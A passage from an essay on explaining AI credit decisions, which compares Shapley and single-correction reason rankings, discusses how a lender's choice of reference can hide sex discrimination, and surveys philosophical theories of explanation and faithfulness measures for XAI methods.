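| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | Refused |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. If the utilization figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would get her the loan. Dividing the joint effect avoids counting it twice, but the law doesn't require shares of responsibility, and a notice contains no numbers.

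Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also gives no weight to either of two factors that are each enough to trigger the same penalty, as Shanklin and colleagues note. It can also select the wrong combination of factors to correct. If the limit in the example is 2.75, the applicant has to correct delinquency and either utilization or credit history. The Shapley ranking selects delinquency and inquiries, and the ranking by single corrections selects credit history and utilization. The lender would refuse her again if she corrected either pair.

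The lender could name all four factors, but that wouldn't tell the applicant which to correct first, and if the model had dozens of features, the lender would still have to choose which to name. Other disclosures can make the applicant less dependent on that choice. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan and give them a way to correct errors, starting in January 2027. The applicant could then find the mistake in her utilization figure even if the notice didn't mention it.

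### Helping the applicant and exposing discrimination

The two purposes of a notice can call for different reasons. Suppose a lender's model illegally adds 3 points if the applicant is a woman, adds 2 for high credit utilization, and refuses anyone with more than 3.5 points. A woman with high utilization has 5 points. Citing her utilization would help her get the loan, because lowering it would bring her to 3 points. The reason that would expose the discrimination is her sex, because a man with the same utilization would have only 2 points and get the loan.

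The accuracy rule requires the lender to disclose both reasons, since the applicant would have got the loan if either had been absent. But a lender that uses the Shapley procedure can choose a reference that removes one of them from the explanation.

| Approved reference | Contribution of sex | Contribution of utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with low utilization | 0 | 2 |
| Man with high utilization | 3 | 0 |
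| Man with low utilization | 3 | 2 |

The reference in the first row is the best for advice, because it is the only one of the three profiles that she could match, but it is the worst for exposing discrimination, because it gives her sex a contribution of zero however the model uses it. The model has no interactions, so this conflict comes entirely from the choice of reference. One solution is to limit what the notice can hide, for example by requiring the reference to differ from the applicant in any protected characteristic the model uses. This leaves only the last two rows, and the last better meets the requirement to name every principal reason.

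Even an accurate notice reveals only direct use of a protected characteristic. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions. A notice that gives "rental history" as the reason may be true without revealing that rental history is a proxy for race. To find that out, someone has to compare decisions across many applicants.

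### The lender's freedom to choose

The lender makes every choice that the rules leave open, and it may prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging, the provider and the recipient both want the most informative explanation. A refused loan creates an adversarial setting, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision. The lender can influence the explanation through the method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data, even if every calculation is correct.

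Their experiments suggest that this freedom is large. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the explanations that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. In an artificial example with two population groups, changing the reference from the whole dataset to one group moved nearly all of the attribution from one feature to another. The table above shows the same effect.

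Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are of very limited use in adversarial settings. They argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. This argument is persuasive when the concern is discrimination. In the example above, an examiner could change only the applicant's sex and see the refusal become an approval, whatever reference the lender had chosen.

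It is less persuasive as an argument against giving applicants reasons, because an applicant usually can't query the model and needs something to act on. US rules also limit the lender's freedom by forbidding it to name a factor that its scoring system didn't use. The legal analysis by Bordt and colleagues concerns European law, including a draft of the EU's AI Act, which was much less definite about what an explanation must contain.

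### Limiting that freedom

Fixing the method before any applications arrive would stop a lender from picking a convenient explanation for each person. But the lender could still test several defensible methods on past applicants and adopt one that rarely mentions an unwelcome factor. A regulator could prevent some of this by prescribing the reference. The average of applicants who just passed is a good candidate because it is close to the limit and the same for everyone. In a model with interactions, however, that average may not match any real applicant and might not even pass. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* avoids this by calculating Shapley values against several passing references and averaging the results, but someone still has to choose the references and their weights.

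Publishing the method goes further. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting each choice with its justification so that others can examine both. An examiner could then recalculate a lender's notices with another defensible reference and count how often the reasons change. If they rarely change, the lender's freedom to choose a reference matters little. Bordt and colleagues object that even with the source code and training data, an examiner has no correct explanation to compare with the lender's. That is true, but an examiner can still show that a choice defeats its stated purpose. For example, a reference of the applicant's own sex defeats the purpose of exposing sex discrimination.

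Publication helps only if someone checks what is published. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint from the group Better Markets that a federal bank regulator's AI framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons.

A lender could instead use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. An additive model has no interactions, so there is no dispute about how to divide them. People can still disagree about references, as they could in the examples with missed payments and the applicant's sex, which both used additive models. But if the lender publishes the whole scoring formula, an applicant can calculate the effect of any change herself, anyone can see whether the formula includes sex, and nobody has to select one explanation for her. Bordt and colleagues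 expect that much of their criticism would not apply to simple models, but they know of no research that tests such models in adversarial settings.

A simpler model may be somewhat less accurate, as the linear models were in the PEAR experiments, though additive models with curved terms might do better.

A simple model can also make decisions that are hard to justify to an applicant. Nair and colleagues criticise the common practice of sorting values such as income into bands, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of a boundary can get different decisions. They also want the predicted risk to rise or fall consistently with a factor wherever lenders have good reason to expect it. Their own network met this condition for six of its ten features, but not for total debt. The second applicant in their example owed far more than the reference, yet her debt slightly lowered her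 predicted risk. The lender can correct that only by changing the model.

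## Whether there is a fact about which explanation is best

A lender can choose an explanation that suits its legal purpose whether or not any explanation is correct. It can miss the correct explanation only if there is one, and otherwise it can only pick something useful. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether there is a correct explanation, mostly with natural events in mind. The three-feature model f = 3·x1·x2 + 2·x3 is a good test of their positions because anyone can calculate all its outputs.

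### Facts about what depends on what

Much of the modern debate responds to the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reviews the model, on which people explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions at the time. Schuster and Boge repeat a standard objection to it. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and trigonometry, but we can deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length in the same way, and that doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

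The same thing happens with f. If every feature is 0 or 1, only the input (1, 1, 1) gives an output of 5, so anyone who knows the formula and the output can deduce that x1 is 1. But the output doesn't explain why x1 is 1. If x1 records a missed payment, it is 1 because the applicant missed a payment before the model ran.

Causal accounts of explanation avoid this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) surveys those developed since about 1990, of which James Woodward's is probably the best known. For Woodward, an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if someone had intervened on something else. Resetting x1 to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 2, but overwriting the output with a 2 leaves x1 at 1. So x1 helps explain the output, but the output doesn't explain x1.

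The best argument for this view is that it makes explanations useful and lets them be wrong. Someone who believes that resetting x3 will bring the output down to 2 can try it and will get 3, whatever anyone's interests or expectations.

But these facts do not include a single number for the effect of x1, because that effect depends on x2. No further fact of this kind determines which effect to report or whether to average them.

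### Facts about mechanisms

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, want an explanation to describe more than how outputs depend on inputs. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that cross a gap, bind to receptors and change the second cell's voltage. Describing these steps explains the signal. Machamer, Darden and Craver call a description that mentions only inputs, outputs and changes of state "impoverished". They confine their account to molecular biology and neurobiology and leave open how far it extends.

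Two different programs can compute f for inputs of zeros and ones. One multiplies x1 by x2, triples the product and adds twice x3. The other stores all eight outputs in a table and looks up the right row. Any method that uses only these outputs explains both programs in the same way. A mechanist would explain them differently, because the second program never multiplies anything. Whether a program multiplies x1 by x2 has one answer for each program, but the outputs don't reveal it.

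Mechanists can also distinguish an incomplete explanation from a mistaken one. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed where the energy comes from but included no step that puts the amino acids in order. James Watson's 1954 diagram did address the order, but it relied on an early idea about molecules fitting together geometrically, which biologists later replaced with one based on hydrogen bonds. Machamer and colleagues can say what each diagram lacked or got wrong without asking who wanted the explanation.

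Machamer and colleagues accept that a description of a mechanism has to stop somewhere and that where it stops depends on the field, so their account still depends partly on interests. Neurobiologists, for example, usually stop at molecules rather than continuing to quantum physics. A description of the multiplying program could likewise stop at the multiplication, at the logic gates that carry it out or at the voltages in the chip. All three descriptions would be correct, and the mechanism doesn't determine which is best. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, asks mechanists for constraints on what counts as explanatory.

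### Explanations as answers to questions

*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen 1980) begins with a story in which a guest on a terrace asks why a nearby tower has to cast such a long shadow. His host explains the shadow by the tower's height, which he chose to honour Marie Antoinette, with one foot for each year since her birth. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the host had murdered a maid he loved, and had built the tower high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he first declared his love. Her account reverses the host's by using the shadow to explain the height.

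The story is meant as evidence that even the direction of an explanation can depend on context. A causal theorist has a good reply, which is that the host's wish for a shadow explains the height, and he had the wish before he built the tower. The more lasting part of the theory is its account of what people ask when they ask why. For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

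- The topic is the fact to explain, such as the output being 5.
- The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, such as an output of 2 or 3.
- The relevance relation determines what kind of reason counts. "Why does blood circulate?" can ask for a cause (the heart pumps it) or a function (it carries oxygen).

Suppose a feature's value counts as a relevant reason for f's output if resetting that feature would have produced the alternative. "Why 5 rather than 3?" then has one answer, that x3 is 1. "Why 5 rather than 2?" has two answers, because resetting either x1 or x2 would have produced 2. "Why 5 rather than 4?" has no answer, because no combination of resets produces 4, so the right response is to reject the question. If the relevance relation also allows features to take other values, the question has an answer, since the output is 4 when x3 is 0.5.

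The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts so few restrictions on relevance that almost anything can explain almost anything. A lender could declare that only x3 is relevant and cite it in answer to every question. Van Fraassen's defenders consider this a misreading. His theory has a second stage, in which people evaluate the relevant answers, partly by how much each favours the topic over its alternatives. They have to ignore the known output when they do this, because it would make the topic certain. The table shows the result for f if each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

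| Information | Odds of 5 against 2 | Odds of 5 against 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1 |
| x1 is 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| x3 is 1 | 1 to 3 | Certain (3 is impossible) |

Citing x3 does not favour 5 over 2, so it is a poor answer to that question even if a lender calls it relevant. The second stage thus blocks the worst abuses in this example. But it depends on the background information people use, and van Fraassen admits that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how to select that information.

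This may be less of a concession to context than it seems. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that a theory is thoroughly pragmatic only if explanations have a contextual element that remains once the context is explicit. There is little such element in f. Context determines which question people ask, but once they specify the contrast, the relevance relation and the probabilities, everyone who does the arithmetic gets the same result, whatever their interests.

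### Several correct explanations, or none

Pluralists accept that one phenomenon can have several correct explanations. Schuster and Boge, who take a "strongly pluralist stance", give the example of a rainbow. One explanation deduces it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere, while another describes how sunlight enters raindrops and refracts. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, add that explanation methods don't correspond one to one with types of explanation. A heatmap and a set of Shapley values might both help uncover a mechanism, and the same heatmap might also help find a law.

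Pluralism works well for the conflict between occlusion and the Shapley value. Resetting x1 lowers the output of f by 3 (occlusion), and adding x1 raises it by 1.5 on average over all orders (the Shapley value). Both statements are true, and they seem to conflict only when people call both numbers "the contribution of x1".

Under pluralism, an explanation can still be wrong. For example, "Resetting x1 lowers the output by 1.5" is false no matter who asks. Pluralism also needs some standard for which explanations are of interest, because many true statements about f are ones nobody has a reason to ask for.

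A sceptic holds that "correct" means nothing until someone supplies a standard. Clark, Zhumagambetov and colleagues (2024) come close to this view in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, where they judge the field's methods, in their current form, unfit for quality control of machine learning. But as their title suggests, they want researchers to define correctness rather than give up on it.

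The sceptic's best example is the question "How much of the 5 is due to x1?" The methods give 0, 1.5 or 3, and no further fact about f would settle which is right. But the table shows that some claims about the explanation of f are correct or incorrect, so the example doesn't justify scepticism about all of them.

| Question about f at (1, 1, 1) | Answer |
|---|---|
| What would the output be if x1 were 0? | 2 |
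| Would x1 raise the output if x2 and x3 were 0? | No |
| How much does x3 add when x1 and x2 are fixed? | 2, whatever their values |
| Which single reset brings the output down to 2? | Either x1 or x2 |
| How much of the 5 is due to x1? | None until someone defines "due to" |
| Which feature matters most? | None until someone defines "matters" |

The last two questions are the ones people most often want an attribution to answer. They look like the others, which is probably why so many researchers have expected each to have one answer.

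### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When methods conflict, some people conclude that no correct explanation exists, some that one exists but nobody can know it, and some that many exist. Each conclusion is correct for a different question about f, but the first is incompatible with the other two, and people often move between them without noticing.

There is no share of the 3 that x1 produced independently of x2, so no explanation of that share can be correct.

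Someone who sees only cases in which x1 and x2 match can't know which explanation is correct, even though a correct one exists. The model might be f or the earlier g = 3·x1 + 2·x3, and whether it uses x2 is a fact that those cases can't reveal. Running the model on (1, 0, 1) would show which one it is, because f outputs 2 there and g outputs 5.

**Many correct explanations exist** for why the output is 5 rather than 2, since resetting x1 or x2 would have been enough.

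Methods can disagree in all three situations, so disagreement doesn't show which one applies. If the question has a false presupposition, it needs rewording, and if facts are hidden, researchers need more access to the model. If several answers are correct, they may all belong in the report. More access won't help with every conflict. For example, the researchers who found thousands of interpretations of one tiny XOR network could already see every weight.

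In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) examined the assumptions behind explanation methods about whether explanations exist and how people can know them. They read the papers that introduced well-known methods and sorted the methods into four groups by how each paper justified its explanations.

| Group | Does an explanation exist? | How can people know it? | Examples |
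|---|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | Yes | Fully, by analysing the model | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Contemporary realist | Yes | Only from a particular standpoint | LIME, SHAP, GradCAM |
| Interpretive | Only in human minds | By building one that fits human understanding | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Postmodern | Only in relation to other inputs or models | By comparison | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |

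The table usefully separates whether a correct explanation exists from whether we know what it is. It also shows that a small technical change can matter a lot, since the plain gradient and integrated gradients use the same derivatives but fall at opposite ends of the table. It has no column for how many correct explanations there are, although Mattioli and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that explanations are almost never unique.

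They also argue that comparing methods from different groups may be meaningless, and that scientists who test DeepLIFT contradict its assumptions. This is less convincing. SHAP and integrated gradients belong to different groups, partly because SHAP takes its reference from the training data. Yet with the same baseline, the Shapley value and integrated gradients divide the same difference in output, and they give the same result for f. That difference is real even though it is relative to a baseline, just as a mountain's height is real even though people measure it from sea level. A scientist can check whether DeepLIFT's scores add up to the difference in output without taking a view on whether absolute explanations exist.

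People who can't find out how a model works may accept an explanation without believing it is true. Van Fraassen holds that accepting a scientific theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate, roughly, that it fits what people can observe. Müller, Toborek and colleagues apply this view to theories of a black-box model in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*. For someone who sees only cases where x1 and x2 match, f and g are equally adequate, and it would be sensible to believe no more than that. A developer who can run the model on (1, 0, 1), where x1 and x2 differ, has no reason to limit their beliefs in this way.

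### Is faithfulness contested, incomplete or hard to measure?

The dispute about correct explanations parallels the conflict between measures of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues consider three diagnoses of that conflict, adapted from research on measurement.

| Diagnosis | What people disagree about | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Contested concept | Which kinds of fact about the model an explanation has to match | An argument about what faithfulness is |
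| Incomplete specification | Which claim about the model to test, and on which comparisons | Reasons that come from the explanation's use |
| Noisy measurement | How to estimate a quantity they agree on | Validation of the estimates |

They argue for incomplete specification as follows:

1. The eight measures they reconstruct share a standard of accuracy. Each one checks a claim about the model against its outputs at the original input and at altered inputs.
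2. The measures differ in the claim they test, the altered inputs they use and the way they combine the results. All of these concern the content or scope of the claim.
3. Each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original measure does. The measures therefore define different quantities, and are not inaccurate estimates of the same one.
4. Independently of the reconstructions, people can judge accuracy only against a definite claim, and neither an attribution nor a list of important features comes with one.
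5. Faithfulness is therefore a single requirement that leaves the claim open.

The fourth step is the most persuasive. Passengers can't judge an underground map's accuracy until they know whether it is supposed to show distances or only the order of the stations. In the same way, an explanation that names only x1 could mean that the output depends on x1, which is true of f, or that x1 is enough to produce the output, which is false. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) similarly distinguishes evidence, which has no inherent meaning, from the interpretation that gives it meaning.

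The third step needs more support. A mercury thermometer responds to the volume of a liquid and an electronic one to resistance, yet both indicate temperature. Measures of faithfulness might likewise be related to some deeper quantity, but anyone who believes this has to identify the quantity and show that the measures converge on it under good conditions. Conditions are nearly ideal for f, where the two versions of infidelity are exact, and they still conflict. Noise can't explain that conflict, though it may well add to the conflicts on real models.

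A mechanist would reject the first step. The measures share a standard partly because Shanklin and colleagues admit only measures that judge an explanation by the model's outputs. Any such measure must give an explanation the same score for the program that multiplies and the program that looks up its answers, because their outputs are the same. Yet "it multiplies x1 by x2 first" is true only of the program that multiplies. Because the standard can't reflect this difference, the mechanist would see it as one side of a dispute about what faithfulness is. Shanklin and colleagues themselves describe that kind of dispute as a contested concept. One of their examples is an account on which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it.

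They limit their conclusion to output-based measures of attributions and lists of features, and it is well supported within that limit. They also leave open whether some choices, such as the reference for removed features, belong to specification or measurement.

Their fourth step may have wider implications than they draw from it. If accuracy always depends on the claim, then people who describe a program's steps and people who predict its outputs are making different claims, and both can be right. Choosing between them is then also a matter of specification. A mechanist can resist this only by insisting that a statement about outputs never explains anything, which is hard to maintain when a loan applicant wants to know which correction would get her the loan.

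### What readers take an explanation to mean

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe faithfulness as "vague and incomplete" and propose to complete it by considering what people read into an explanation. Their case study is a text classifier in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had therefore counted the highlight as faithful by construction.

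Jacovi and Goldberg found that such a highlight can still be useless. The selector might make the decision itself and encode it in the pattern of highlighting, for instance by highlighting the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another. They call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether this could happen, they trained another network to predict the decision from the pattern alone. On film reviews with two classes, it was right 54% to 69% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. On news articles with four classes, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The pattern therefore carries some information about the decision, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor uses it.

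In another failure, the highlight omits the word that determined the selector's decision. In one imagined example, a reviewer is disappointed that a film about the history of Iran is so short. The selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" but highlight only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same classification. Although the predictor sees only "disappointed", changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the decision, and a reader of the highlight would not suspect this.

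Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people attribute intentions to a model as well as causes. Some readers take a highlight for a summary on which the model based its decision, and others take it for evidence supporting a decision already made. Jacovi and Goldberg call a method faithful if it accurately describes the causes of a decision, and human-aligned if the model also behaves as readers' interpretation leads them to expect. They list six claims that readers might reasonably make about a highlight, such as that it supports the decision, is sufficient for the decision, or includes everything that influenced the decision. Classifiers that first select a highlight and then predict from it guarantee none of the six.

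Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reverse the order. The predictor classifies the full text, the selector chooses words that support the result, and a final check confirms that the predictor reaches the same result from those words alone. This guarantees that the highlight supports the decision, came after it and is sufficient for it, but not that it is complete or unique. For example, both of the minimal sufficient sets found earlier for f, {x3} and {x1, x2}, would pass the check. They accept that many highlights may pass, and choose among them by asking why the model preferred one class to a specific alternative. This is the same device as van Fraassen's contrast class.

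The two proposals differ when readers misunderstand an explanation. Suppose applicants take a Shapley value of 1.5 to mean that the output would fall by 1.5 without x1, when it would fall by 3. Jacovi and Goldberg would call the explanation misaligned, because it leads these readers to expect something false. Shanklin and colleagues would ask whether the setting justifies reading the number that way. Starting from actual readers protects better against explanations that are true but misleading. But readers differ, and no single highlight can be aligned with both those who expect a summary and those who expect evidence. Printing the intended claim next to the numbers would help under either proposal.

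Under both proposals, an explanation's faithfulness does not depend on how persuasive it is. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people want to understand how a model reached its decision, not to be convinced that it was right. They see pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem, because a convincing explanation of a wrong decision is more like a lie than an honest mistake.

### Measuring, inferring or deciding

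The meaning of "optimal" also depends on what people do when they evaluate an explanation. If they are measuring a quality that every explanation has in some amount, the optimal explanation has the most of it, and conflicting scores are errors. This description fits well once someone has fixed the claim and the test. For example, the attribution (3, 3, 2) for f has the lowest infidelity when the test removes one feature at a time.

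A single score is a poor description of explanatory quality as a whole. Van Fraassen evaluates an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic and how it compares with other answers, including whether one of them makes it irrelevant. In one of his examples, a university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. If Janet applied to the history department and was rejected, her choice of department is a better explanation than her sex, which made almost no difference within the department. Van Fraassen gives no formula for weighing these considerations, and he doubts the value of combining them into a "single-valued measurement".

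Boge and Mosig treat evaluation as a kind of inference. In their view, explanations that people develop with the help of XAI should make predictions that could turn out false. Their model is the history of scurvy. Lemons cured sailors, but boiled lemon juice and West Indian limes often failed, which ruled out the idea that any citrus juice would do. Vitamin C explained both the cures and the failures. They measure how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E with a formula from the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger:

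power = [ P(H given E) − P(H given not-E) ] / [ P(H given E) + P(H given not-E) ].

All the probabilities are also conditional on the earlier evidence. The result runs from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E.

Suppose the earlier evidence leaves f and g equally likely, because x1 and x2 always matched. Someone then runs the model on (1, 0, 1), where f predicts a reading of 2 and g predicts 5, and gets 2. If readings are right 90% of the time and otherwise show the value the other explanation predicts, f now has a probability of 0.9. A reading of 5 would have given it a probability of 0.1. The explanatory power of f is therefore (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, and that of g is −0.8. "Optimal" here means best supported among the available explanations, so a new explanation or a new test can change which one is optimal.

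Such a test can be informative even if the mechanism remains unknown. Boge and Mosig describe experiments in particle physics in which adding certain physical quantities to a network's training data hardly improved its performance, but removing the information about them ruined it. The network had evidently learned to compute these quantities itself, though the experiments didn't show how.

However, inference gives no way to choose between occlusion and the Shapley value. Boge and Mosig require that rival hypotheses exclude each other, or at least that accepting one removes the other's explanatory power. The two attributions meet neither condition. Both follow from f, and they predict the same output for every input, so no experiment on the model can favour one of them.

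If evaluation is instead a practical decision, the optimal explanation is the one that best serves someone's aim. Janiesch, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) hold that what counts as a good explanation depends on goals, stakeholders and context. In the refused loan example, the best explanation for the applicant can differ from the best one for an examiner. Usefulness is not sufficient, though, because a false explanation can also be useful. An applicant who is told that her debts caused the refusal might benefit by paying them off, even if the model ignored them. Anyone choosing an explanation for her therefore has to exclude the false ones first.

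These accounts can each describe a different part of the same evaluation. Someone who wants to help an applicant correct her record decides to ask about the effect of correcting one feature at a time. Tests then establish that the model is f, not g, and a calculation gives (3, 3, 2). The model determines the results of the tests and the calculation, but the reason for asking about single corrections has to come from outside the model.
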